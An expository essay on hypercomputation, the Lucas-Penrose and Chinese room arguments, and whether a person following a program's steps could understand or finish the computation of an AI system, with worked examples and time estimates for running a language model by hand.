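Hava Siegelmann showed that a neural network could compute more than a Turing machine can if its weights were exact real numbers, with infinitely many digits. This works because one such number can store infinitely many answers. For example, if we number all the programs, the nth binary digit of a weight after the point could be 1 if program n stops and 0 if it doesn't.

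A network can read off the digits by repeated doubling. For a short example, take the weight 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary:

- Doubling 0.625 gives 1.25. This is at least 1, so the first digit is 1. Subtract 1 to leave 0.25.
- Doubling 0.25 gives 0.5. This is less than 1, so the second digit is 0.
- Doubling 0.5 gives 1, so the third digit is 1.

Programs 1 and 3 therefore stop, and program 2 runs forever.

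However, doubling the number also doubles any error in it. If the weight is wrong by one part in a billion, the error grows to about 1 after thirty doublings and the digits become meaningless. An engineer would also need to know the solution to the halting problem already to set the weight. Siegelmann's result is a theorem about an idealized network and does not apply to the networks in current AI systems, which often store each weight in 16 binary digits, allowing at most 65,536 values.

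Random events can also produce an infinite sequence that no Turing machine can. Suppose a detector prints 1 for each second in which an atom in a radioactive sample decays and 0 for each second in which none does. If the decays are truly random and the detector runs forever, its output will almost certainly be uncomputable, because there are vastly more infinite sequences than programs.

But the detector doesn't solve any problem. Nobody can give it a question to answer, and running it again will produce a different sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computing a function requires a rule that fixes the right output in advance, and a random process has no such rule. In any case, a person can use the same detector.

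### Parallel machines

Turing's argument does not directly apply to a parallel machine, which can change any number of symbols at once. Gandy filled this gap in 1980 with a theorem about machines that meet certain conditions:

- The machine consists of separate parts, of a limited number of types, and works in separate steps.
- Its parts cannot be smaller than some fixed size.
- Signals cannot travel faster than some fixed speed.
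- The nearby parts determine how each part changes.

Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that a machine of this kind can. The conditions on size and speed limit how many other parts can affect any given part in one step. Those parts can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so a finite table can list what happens in each case. A person can then use the table to update the parts one by one, as with Turing's five-unit network.

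Gandy's theorem covers ordinary computers, however many processors they have. It leaves out machines whose quantities vary continuously, and Gandy observed that the theorem would fail under Newton's physics, where speed has no upper limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also leaves out the relativistic computer, even though that machine has separate parts and involves no randomness. The theorem therefore does not prove the maximality thesis, but it shows which physical assumptions a hypercomputer would have to violate.

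### Quantum computers

Quantum computers are the most promising candidates for machines whose steps a person can't perform, because they actually exist. Their basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, which two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe. Anyone who measures the qubit gets 0 with probability *a*² and 1 with probability *b*². (In general these are complex numbers, and the rule is slightly different.)

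One common operation replaces *a* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *b* with (*a* − *b*)/√2. If a qubit starts as a definite 0, then *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. After the operation, both are about 0.71, so a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Repeating the operation before measuring the qubit returns *a* to 1 and *b* to 0, so a measurement is certain to give 0. Tossing a coin a second time, by contrast, leaves the result just as random.

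In one sense, a quantum computer takes steps that no human can, because nobody can put a pencil mark into a combination of 0 and 1. But a person can calculate the effect of those steps with ordinary arithmetic, as in the previous paragraph, and can roll dice to determine the measurement results. The same method works for any number of qubits. The list of numbers doubles in length with each additional qubit, so the calculation is impractical for large machines but possible in principle.

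Quantum computers are faster at some problems, such as finding the factors of large numbers, but they compute no functions that a Turing machine can't. The physicist David Deutsch, who described a universal quantum computer in 1985, did argue that it could simulate physical systems perfectly and that a Turing machine could not. A Turing machine can't perfectly simulate a quantity that varies continuously, but it may be able to approximate the quantity as closely as anyone wants. This limit is different from its inability to solve the halting problem.

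Tien Kieu has proposed a quantum machine that would determine whether any equation, such as *x*² + *y*² = *z*² + 7, has a solution in whole numbers, which no Turing machine can do for every equation. The user would set up a quantum system whose lowest-energy state encodes the answer, then let it evolve into that state. Critics point out that the system would need infinitely precise settings. The user would also need to know when it had reached the right state, which is itself an uncomputable problem.

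Whether physics allows a hypercomputer is still an open question. In *Hypercomputation*, Ord thinks people have ruled one out on very weak evidence, since the failure to design one may only show that it is difficult. He compares this to geometry before Einstein, when people assumed that space obeyed Euclid's axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more sceptical, because every computer that anyone has built or started to build computes only what a Turing machine can.

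The proposals keep failing because they need an infinite amount of something, whether steps, precision, speed or memory. This pattern is probably better evidence against such machines than the failures alone. A future theory of physics might show that one of these is possible, but there is currently little reason to expect this.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

Some philosophers and scientists think that hypercomputers do exist, or something like them, and that they are us. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Lucas and relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for proving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues roughly as follows:

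1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and initial assumptions. One can therefore write down a formal system, S, that proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true.
2. If S is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a sentence, G, which means in effect "G has no proof in S".
3. If S proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore cannot prove G. Since this is just what G means, G is true.
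4. The machine cannot produce G, but a person who understands this reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person is therefore not that machine, and the same argument works against any other machine.

Adding G to the machine's assumptions produces a different machine, with a different formal system and a new sentence that it cannot prove. Programming the machine to keep adding such sentences doesn't remove this limit, because the program is a finite rule, and Gödel's method applies to the system that includes it.

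The main problem is in the fourth step. The reasoning shows only that G is true *if S is consistent*, and S can normally prove that conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that S is consistent. We may have good reasons to believe this about a simple system, but it is much harder to know it about a system that is supposed to capture all of our mathematical reasoning. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Hilary Putnam and others raised this objection early on.

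Lucas replies that people do contradict themselves, but by mistake, and withdraw one of the statements when they notice. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people don't believe just anything. He also thinks we have to assume our own consistency to reason at all.

But having to assume something does not make it true, and a contradiction might be too well hidden for anyone to have noticed. Lucas himself mentions that intuitive set theory turned out to be inconsistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives another example of mathematicians' fallibility, from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years.

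Benacerraf raised a different objection, that each of us may be a machine with a program too complicated for us ever to understand well enough to construct its Gödel sentence. Lucas answers that other mathematicians and computers could help. Wright (1995), in *Intuitionists Are Not (Turing) Machines*, considers Benacerraf's objection misconceived. He thinks Putnam's objection can also be answered, at least for intuitionists, who hold that a mathematical statement is true only if it can be proved.

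C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. This does not show that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and published a new version in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning, and I know my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Then I can conclude that F is sound, and that it remains sound when I add to it the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this extended system is true. But the extended system also describes my reasoning, so my reasoning should not be able to establish that sentence. Penrose concludes that no formal system captures my reasoning.

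David Chalmers thinks Penrose's mistake is to assume that we know our reasoning is sound. He argues that this assumption leads to a contradiction even without the claim that we are machines. If so, the contradiction Penrose found is not evidence against mechanism. Penrose allows that mathematicians make errors, but says that they can correct them and that their "unassailable" beliefs are sound. McDermott finds this too vague because it is unclear which beliefs count as unassailable.

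In 1951, Gödel drew the more cautious conclusion from his own theorem that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or certain mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. As Koellner (2018) makes clear, the debate is about an idealized human mind, and it is uncertain how much its conclusions would apply to real people, who make mistakes and die. The Lucas-Penrose argument probably fails, because nobody has shown that we can know our own reasoning is consistent.

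If the argument were sound, it would show that people can do something that no program can, not that machines can take steps that people can't.

The Lucas-Penrose argument would not rule out artificial minds, even if it were sound. Lucas accepts that a very complicated construction might develop a mind of its own, but says it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. Penrose thinks that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and on undiscovered physical laws that no computer could simulate. Critics doubt that the brain, which is warm and soft, could sustain the necessary quantum effects. But if Penrose were right, engineers might one day build a device that used the same physics.

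### Programs and other artificial minds

If strong AI means a program running on a digital computer, as it did for Searle, then by definition it takes only steps that a person could perform. A program on a quantum computer is a slight exception, because a person could calculate the effects of its steps but not perform them.

If a strong AI is any artificial system with a mind or general intelligence, physics determines whether it must be limited to steps a human could follow. Its basic operations could be ones that no person can perform, as an enzyme's are, even if a person could in principle work out everything it produces. To produce results that no person could work out even in principle, it would have to be a hypercomputer, and nobody has shown how to build one or that a mind would need to be one.

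## Whether performing the steps brings understanding

If Turing's analysis is right, a person could perform every step of any program that a digital computer can run. Some writers use the same theory to draw the much stronger conclusion that people could understand any AI system or alien, however intelligent, and anything it told them.

The science fiction writer Greg Egan argued along these lines in an interview with the philosopher Russell Blackford, who posted an extract as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). Egan compared two of his computers, an Amiga 500 from 1988 and an iMac from 2008. With the patience to swap floppy disks all day, he could have programmed the Amiga to do anything the iMac did except respond to events in real time. He suspected that minds are similar. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster and have more facts available, but they would be using the same general-purpose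 tools as us. With enough patience "and a very large notebook", we could understand whatever they told us.

The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar conclusion in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He added that our brains are already universal in the range of computations they can carry out.

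### From universality to understanding

The simplest argument from Turing's theory to this conclusion has five steps:

1. A universal machine can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.
2. Some computation reproduces whatever a mind does, whether the mind is human, artificial or alien.
3. A person with pencil and paper can do whatever a universal machine can, given enough time and paper.
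4. A person could therefore carry out a computation that reproduces any mind.
5. People can therefore understand any mind, including whatever that mind understands.

Deutsch has a separate case for the conclusion, so he does not argue in quite this way. But if this version worked, it would be enough on its own.

The claim about universal machines holds for everything except hypercomputers, which nobody knows how to build. Deutsch bases the claim about minds on physics. In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he writes that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object in as much detail as one likes. That includes brains, which are physical objects. In a passage from the full essay, quoted in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he says that this was only a guess until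 he proved it in the 1980s with the quantum theory of computation.

In his address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, even Searle accepts that a computer could simulate the brain's operations in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. He denies only that the simulation would have a mind.

The first four steps therefore look fairly secure. The trouble comes between the fourth and the fifth, where "carry out" turns into "understand".

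Understanding a mind could mean understanding how it works, as an engineer understands an engine, or understanding its ideas, as a student comes to understand a teacher's. Egan meant the second, because he was talking about what the aliens would have to say. Someone worried about a very capable AI system would probably want both.

### Inside the Chinese room

Searle designed the Chinese room thought experiment to show that a program cannot give a computer a mind. It is also a good test of whether performing a computation gives a person understanding.

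Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. The rules identify each symbol only by its shape. He follows them to choose which symbols to pass out of the room in response to the third batch.

Unknown to Searle, the people outside call the first batch a "script", which contains background information about, say, how restaurants work. They call the second batch a "story", the third "questions" about the story, the symbols he passes out "answers", and the English rules the "program". With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

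The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, and his answers seem as good to them as his Chinese ones. But he answers in English because he knows what the words mean, whereas in Chinese he matches symbols that are meaningless to him.

Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his later summary of the reason: "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have".

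The argument from universality fails if Searle is right about the man, even if he is wrong about computers, as many people think. The man carries out, step by step, a computation that produces perfect answers in Chinese, and he doesn't learn what any of the words mean.

The same thing would happen with an AI system. Suppose a future system has discovered a new law of physics, and a person works through all of its multiplications on paper. If the result is a page of clear English, the person can read it and perhaps learn the law, but so could anyone else who read the page without doing the multiplications. If the result is in a notation that nobody knows, the person will not have learned the law by doing them.

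### Who understands, if anyone does

The best-known objection to Searle is the systems reply, which he says he heard at Berkeley. On this view, the man does not understand the story himself, but he is part of a larger system that does. The system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

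Some supporters of the systems reply say that the man would then contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also objects that the only reason to think the Chinese subsystem understands anything is that it gives the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough. A stomach can also be described as processing information, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

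Others suggested a program that simulates each nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagined the man operating a huge system of water pipes, with a valve for every connection between nerve cells. The man looks up which valves to open, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

Searle's answer that the man could memorise the whole system assumes, without proof, that if some part of the man understood Chinese, the man himself would too. But a computer can simulate a second computer whose files the first computer's programs cannot open. Perhaps a person could similarly contain a mind whose understanding they do not share. Searle has not ruled this out, but his opponents have not shown that the system does understand, and philosophers still disagree after more than forty years.

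The argument from universality fails whether Searle or the supporters of the systems reply are right, because both accept that the man who follows the rules doesn't understand Chinese. Searle says that nothing in the room understands it, while his opponents say that the system as a whole does.

The same goes for Egan's very large notebook. If a person used it to work through an alien's thoughts step by step, then on the systems reply there would be an alien mind that understood those thoughts, but the person turning the pages would not share that understanding.

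Egan's comparison with the Amiga is also weaker than it first seems. An Amiga that simulates an iMac can run the iMac's word processor, very slowly, but the Amiga's own word processor doesn't gain any features. What a person can understand depends on the concepts and knowledge they have, so in this respect a human mind is more like the Amiga's word processor than the Amiga itself.

One of Egan's readers, D, made a similar point with chess. The programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, but Rybka is about 400 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, which means it should score about ten points for every one Chessmaster scores. Another reader, wsinda, objected that earthworms have neurons too, so by Egan's reasoning they should in theory be able to understand us. This objection is less convincing, because earthworms, unlike people, cannot follow written instructions.

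### Running a program and explaining it

Performing the steps doesn't tell a person how a system works, either. An old method of multiplication shows this on a small scale. To multiply 13 by 24, write the two numbers side by side. Halve the left-hand number repeatedly, ignoring remainders, and double the right-hand one each time:

| Halve | Double | Keep? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24 | Yes |
| 6 | 48 | No, because 6 is even |
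| 3 | 96 | Yes |
| 1 | 192 | Yes |

Adding the right-hand numbers from the rows where the left-hand number is odd then gives 24 + 96 + 192 = 312, which is correct.

A person could do this every day for years and have no idea why it works. It works because 13 is 1 + 4 + 8, so 13 times 24 is one 24, plus four 24s, plus eight 24s. The halving determines which multiples of 24 to add. This explanation takes a few seconds to grasp, but it is not one of the steps of the method, and doing more multiplications does not provide it.

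Someone who can perform a procedure has an advantage in explaining it. They can stop halfway, try very small numbers, or change a rule and see what goes wrong. A curious person who tried this method on 1, 2, 4 and 8 would probably soon work out what the halving does. But to do so they would have to guess at an explanation and test it, which is more than performing the steps. It doesn't follow from Turing's analysis of the human computer that a person can always do this successfully, since he deliberately described work that takes no insight.

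### Programs that nobody has

To carry out a computation, a person also needs the program. Nobody has the program of an AI system that does not exist yet, so nobody can simulate it to find out what it will think or do.

A defender of the argument can answer that it concerns what is possible in principle, and that once someone builds the system, a person could carry out its program. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument much less reassuring to anyone who hopes to understand a powerful system before switching it on.

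After the system exists, people might still see only its answers. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a small program that Turing set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number. He was answering the claim that people cannot be machines because nobody has found the laws that govern their behaviour. If a thousand years of observation could not reveal the rules of such a small program, the failure to find such laws in people proves very little.

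A simpler rule shows how this can happen. Take a four-digit number, square it, write the result with eight digits (adding a zero at the front if necessary), and keep the middle four. Do this three times in all. Starting from 1234, the first square is 01522756, which leaves 5227. The second is 27321529, which leaves 3215, and the third is 10336225, which leaves 3362. The next two starting numbers give very different replies:

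| Number given | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1234 | 3362 |
| 1235 | 0472 |
| 1236 | 9063 |

Few people could predict the reply to 1237 from this table alone, but anyone who knows the rule can work out in a couple of minutes that it is 0120.

Turing's example is therefore evidence about people who lack the program, whereas the man in the Chinese room has all of the rules in front of him. But he can have the rules without knowing what follows from them. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all of its consequences. Machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated enough to know what to expect. He also remarked that most programs we could put into a computer would make it do something "that we cannot make sense of at all".

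### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch has a better way to reach the conclusion, because he does not think understanding is just computation. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he divides his case into hardware, meaning a brain's speed, memory and range of computations, and software, particularly explanations. He claims that people are universal explainers, who can explain anything that can be explained.

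For Deutsch, an explanation is more than a correct output. He thinks that people create explanations by conjecture and criticism, which means guessing and then looking for faults in the guess. In the full *Aeon* essay, he asks how one would write a program to produce new explanations of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity seems to hold galaxies together. Listing the acceptable explanations in advance would not work, because a programmer who could write that list would already have created the explanations.

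He extends the claim to AI in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He guesses that any genuine AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and therefore a person. He tentatively assumes that a mind either can explain everything explicable or falls far short of it, with no levels in between. If so, humans and AI systems can understand the same things, although one may be much quicker.

This claim does not follow from the universality of computation. Egan's Amiga was a universal computer, given enough floppy disks, but it explained nothing. Deutsch would agree, since he writes in the *Aeon* essay that an artificial general intelligence would have to be qualitatively different from every other kind of program. The universality of computation does not follow from his claim either, since someone who thought, like Penrose, that brains do things no computer can do might still believe that people can explain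 everything.

One might try to connect performing the steps with understanding by having a person carry out a computation that produces explanations. A commenter in the forum discussion of Deutsch's essay suggests that a program could generate random hypotheses about dark matter and test them against the data. Another compares this to a program for the board game Go that considers every possible sequence of moves, which would take far too long.

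Following steps by rote would not give a person understanding, even with unlimited time. For example, the person could write out every possible page of text in alphabetical order. If a correct explanation of dark matter fits on one page, it would be in the pile, but the person would have to recognise it. Testing the pages against astronomers' measurements would remove most of the bad ones. The person would then have some pages with correct predictions but would not understand them, much as the man in the Chinese room has correct answers he does not understand.

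The universality of computation plays a smaller role in Deutsch's case. He uses it to answer the objection that other minds might have special hardware for concepts that we lack. In his example, feeling love depends on a particular part of the brain, and someone is born without that part. The part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and Deutsch thinks a person with the device would feel love. In the same way, people could add whatever hardware an alien uses for its concepts.

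But this works for apes as well. Deutsch tells Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect. By that standard, quantum theory is not beyond apes either, but he agrees that it is beyond apes as they are now. So even if we could rebuild ourselves to understand something, that would not show that we can understand it as we are. To show that, Deutsch needs the claim that people, unlike apes, can come to understand it by learning.

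Patel tests this claim on people who struggle to learn. He says that between 21% and 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, meaning they could not add up a bank deposit slip or find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asks whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch says yes, except for people with brain defects. He says the rest lack the right software, just as an English speaker may lack Mandarin, and would have to want to acquire it. He gives the example of relatives who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

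Patel replies that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that the differences are in the hardware. Deutsch answers that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as a trait that leads parents to treat children differently without noticing.

Patel's evidence does not refute Deutsch, because a difference in test scores does not prove that anyone is incapable in principle of learning something. But Deutsch's answers make his claim very hard to test. If a person never understands quantum computing, Deutsch can always say that they were not motivated enough or that they came from the wrong culture.

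His argument in the book is more ambitious. He says that, apart from differences in speed and memory, believing other minds could understand what we cannot is just believing that the world is inexplicable, which amounts to believing in the supernatural. This does not seem right. Dogs cannot understand electrons, but electrons are not supernatural. A thing can have a good explanation that a particular kind of mind cannot grasp.

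### Concepts that may be closed to us

*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) lists Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn as philosophers who think that some questions are beyond human understanding, as some are beyond a dog's. The human brain evolved to deal with practical problems in our ancestors' surroundings, so on this view it would be surprising if it could answer every question about the universe.

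McGinn has developed the idea in most detail. He defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. Vlerick and Boudry identify three conditions in his account:

- The obstacle is in the mind. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but this is because of where we are, and it would be true of any mind in our place.
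- The obstacle is one of principle, so a problem that we merely haven't solved yet does not count.
- The obstacle is complete, so that we cannot produce a true theory of the property at all.

McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He believes this has an ordinary scientific explanation that we will never reach. He thinks we understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, as when we explain water by its molecules. Conscious experience does not seem to be a combination of parts of the brain in this way. McGinn says much the same about free will, the self, meaning and knowledge.

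If he is right, the universality of computation does not help. Even if some other mind understood how brains produce consciousness, a person could carry out that mind's computation with pencil and paper and be as baffled as before.

But the evidence that he is right is thin. It is mainly that philosophers have been confused by these problems for a very long time, which we would also expect if the problems were soluble but very hard. Deutsch takes the opposite view of consciousness, though he too has little more than a general expectation to support it. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, he said that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", and that consciousness seems eminently worth understanding. Rees later challenged his optimism at a meeting on consciousness in Switzerland.

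Vlerick and Boudry have a more precise objection. They distinguish being unable to produce a true theory from being unable to grasp one intuitively, and they argue that McGinn's evidence bears only on intuitive grasp. When he writes that "the head spins in theoretical disarray", he is describing how it feels to think about the problem. It doesn't follow that the true theory is out of reach. Their distinction allows for four situations:

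| Can we produce the true theory? | What do we grasp? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | Why the sun seems to cross the sky |
| No | Nothing | What McGinn thinks our position is on consciousness |
| No | A false theory | What he thinks of philosophers who claim to have explained it |
| Yes | Nothing | The possibility that Vlerick and Boudry say he overlooks |

Quantum mechanics may be an example of the situation in the last row. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions but still disagree on what it implies about the world.

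This is a good objection to McGinn, but most people who hope to understand AI systems are hoping for more than it offers. It means that people might one day have a correct theory of how an AI system thinks, or a correct theory that the system discovered, without being able to make sense of it. They would still be better off than the man in the Chinese room, who does not even know that his symbols are about restaurants.

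One of Egan's readers, That Guy Montag, suggested a different reason to doubt that any thoughts are beyond our understanding. He thought the philosopher Donald Davidson had shown that if aliens are thinking at all, we can translate what they think. Even if that is true, a translation may not be enough for us to understand them, since a five-year-old can listen to a lecture on quantum theory in their own language and understand almost none of it.

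### Tools and other people

The five-year-old may grow up to be a physicist, with the help of teachers, textbooks and mathematical notation. In *The end of science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and Taner Edis argue that people who ask what human brains can understand too often imagine a brain working alone. In The Conversation's *Human intelligence*, Boudry gives the example of the instruments we have built to detect ultraviolet light, X-rays and gravitational waves, which our senses cannot detect.

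Instruments mostly help us to perceive things, but notation can also extend our concepts. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, yet it is easy to work out how many corners it has. A line has 2 ends. Moving the line sideways makes a square, which has 4 corners, and moving the square makes a cube, which has 8. Each move doubles the number, so moving the cube in a fourth direction gives 16. With more work of this kind, mathematicians come to know four-dimensional shapes well enough to prove surprising things about them. It would be odd to say that they do not understand these shapes just because they cannot picture them.

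*The end of science?* goes further, arguing that because people can combine such tools in endless ways, anyone who thinks a mystery is permanent should have to show that no combination would bring us closer to solving it. This seems too demanding, since nobody could check every combination. One could as easily ask optimists to show that some combination will work for every mystery. But the argument does show that the limits of an unaided brain are poor evidence for the limits of human understanding.

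What counts as a tool is less clear. Deutsch likes a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A pencil helps Einstein because the ideas end up in his head, where he can use them to form new ones. An AI system that solves a problem and gives its user the answer is also a tool. If the user and the system together count as a person who understands the solution, people can understand anything an AI system can, but only because the system is doing the understanding. This is the systems reply again, with the user in place of the man in the room.

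The claim is interesting only if the person can grasp the explanation themselves after using the tools. That may depend on its length, because a person has a limited memory and a limited lifetime in which to study it.

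## How time and memory limit what a person can complete

Each step in running a language model is as easy as the arithmetic for a single artificial neuron. A person still could not complete the computation, because there are far too many steps.

### One word piece by hand

A language model writes in word pieces, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Its parameters are the numbers set during training. To produce one word piece, the model multiplies almost every parameter by some other number and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per parameter. Suppose a person takes ten seconds per operation.

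The smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters:

124,000,000 × 2 × 10 seconds = 2.48 billion seconds, or about 79 years

For a model that uses 100 billion parameters, the same sum gives about 63,000 years. Both figures rest on some rough assumptions:

- Ten seconds is a guess, and an optimistic one for multiplying numbers with several digits. At a minute per operation, even the smaller model would take more than 470 years.
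- The person never sleeps or makes a mistake. Working eight hours a day would triple both figures.
- The estimate leaves out some of the work, mainly comparing each word piece with the earlier ones, which takes longer as the text grows.
- It covers a single word piece. Reading one costs about as much as writing one, so the first word of an answer to a ten-piece question would take about ten times as long.
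- The 100 billion are the parameters that the model uses for each word piece. Some models have many more but use only a fraction of them at a time.

The person would also need somewhere to keep the weights. If a sheet of paper holds 500 numbers, 100 billion weights would fill 200 million sheets, a stack about 20 kilometres high.

Training takes far longer. According to Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the number of operations is roughly the number of weights times the number of word pieces in the training text. A person would need more than two million times the age of the universe to train a model with 100 billion weights on a trillion word pieces.

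### Finite people and finite machines

Turing's human computer has unlimited time and paper, so one could argue that these figures don't matter in principle. In 2020 an online commenter called TAG objected that real people and machines are finite, and that a smaller finite machine cannot imitate every larger one.

A machine with limited memory can't imitate every other machine. For example, a mechanical counter with two wheels runs from 00 to 99, so after 100 clicks it is back in its starting state. It therefore can't imitate a counter with three wheels, which takes 1,000 clicks to return to its start. A machine with *n* on-off switches has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, so each additional switch doubles the number. Turing's universal machine can imitate every other machine only because its tape never runs out.

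TAG is right about machines of a fixed size, but a person with a pencil can add memory by writing things down. Someone could watch the two-wheel counter, make a mark on paper each time it returned to 00, and so keep counting until the paper ran out. Deutsch takes this answer further by arguing that computers can supply whatever speed or memory we lack.

People can compute very little without paper. Wolfram puts an adult's working memory at perhaps five to seven items. This limit is probably why the sentence "The cheese that the rat that the cat chased ate was stale" is so hard to understand, although it is grammatical and readers can work it out by writing down who did what.

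It is unclear which aids should count as the person's own. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks why pencil and paper should be allowed if a computer is not. He mentions Andrew Drucker's work showing how a collection of stock photographs can increase the memory available for mental arithmetic.

Paper doesn't give a person any more time, though. In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) point out that a computation can reuse space but not time. A person can rub out a number and write another in its place, but cannot get back the ten seconds it took. Lack of time also limits how much memory a person can use. Šekrst and Skansi compare this to owning a huge factory for one hour, which is too little time even to visit every workstation. At ten seconds per number, someone who lived for 80 years and never slept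 could look up about 250 million numbers, so paper holding more than that would be no use.

Using more memory can sometimes save time. In an example from Šekrst and Skansi, a child multiplies 771 by 81 quickly because she knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56. If she had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers, she wouldn't need to calculate at all. For a language model, however, a table listing the next word piece after every possible text would be far less practical than calculating it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, so the table would need about 10<sup>47</sup> entries just for texts of ten pieces.

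A computer is fast enough to perform the steps, but then the computer has completed the computation and the person has only received the result. So the answer to TAG works for memory but not for time.

### Whether the difference is only one of degree

The table of texts grows so quickly because each additional word piece multiplies its size by 50,257. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, *n*. Its main distinction is between polynomial growth, where the number of steps is at most a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>, and exponential growth, such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

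Ordinary long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. Checking every row of a truth table with *n* variables takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. At ten seconds per step, the times are:

| *n* | *n*<sup>2</sup> steps | 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| 20 | 1 hour | 4 months |
| 50 | 7 hours | 360 million years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> years |

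Computability theory treats fast and slow procedures alike, because an effective procedure only has to finish eventually. Aaronson thinks philosophers have therefore missed an important difference, which he compares to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

His best example comes from Gödel's 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. Church and Turing had shown that no effective procedure determines whether a given formula has a proof. Gödel asked about the narrower problem of whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A machine can always find out by trying every string of *n* symbols, so for computability theory the problem is solved. But if the symbols are 0s and 1s and *n* is 1,000, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings to try, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the machine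 finishes.

Gödel saw that if a method took only about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, machines could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. A polynomial method exists if and only if P = NP, which is still an open question. Computability theory can't express the difference between having such a method and not having one.

The obvious objection is that this is still only a difference of degree, since both columns of the table contain finite numbers and a person who lived long enough could finish either. The boundary between polynomial and exponential methods is also in an odd place. A method that takes 1.00000001<sup>*n*</sup> steps counts as exponential and one that takes *n*<sup>10000</sup> counts as polynomial, but the first is far quicker for any problem of realistic size. A language model takes about two steps per parameter to produce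 a word piece, and a person still can't complete that calculation even though the number of steps grows only linearly.

Aaronson raises the first of these odd cases himself. He answers that in practice polynomial methods have usually been fast and exponential ones slow, and that the boundary does not move when details change, such as the number of tapes a machine has. He regards the distinction as a middle ground between the difference between *n* and 2*n* steps, which depends too much on such details, and the difference between finite and infinite, which ignores almost everything people care about.

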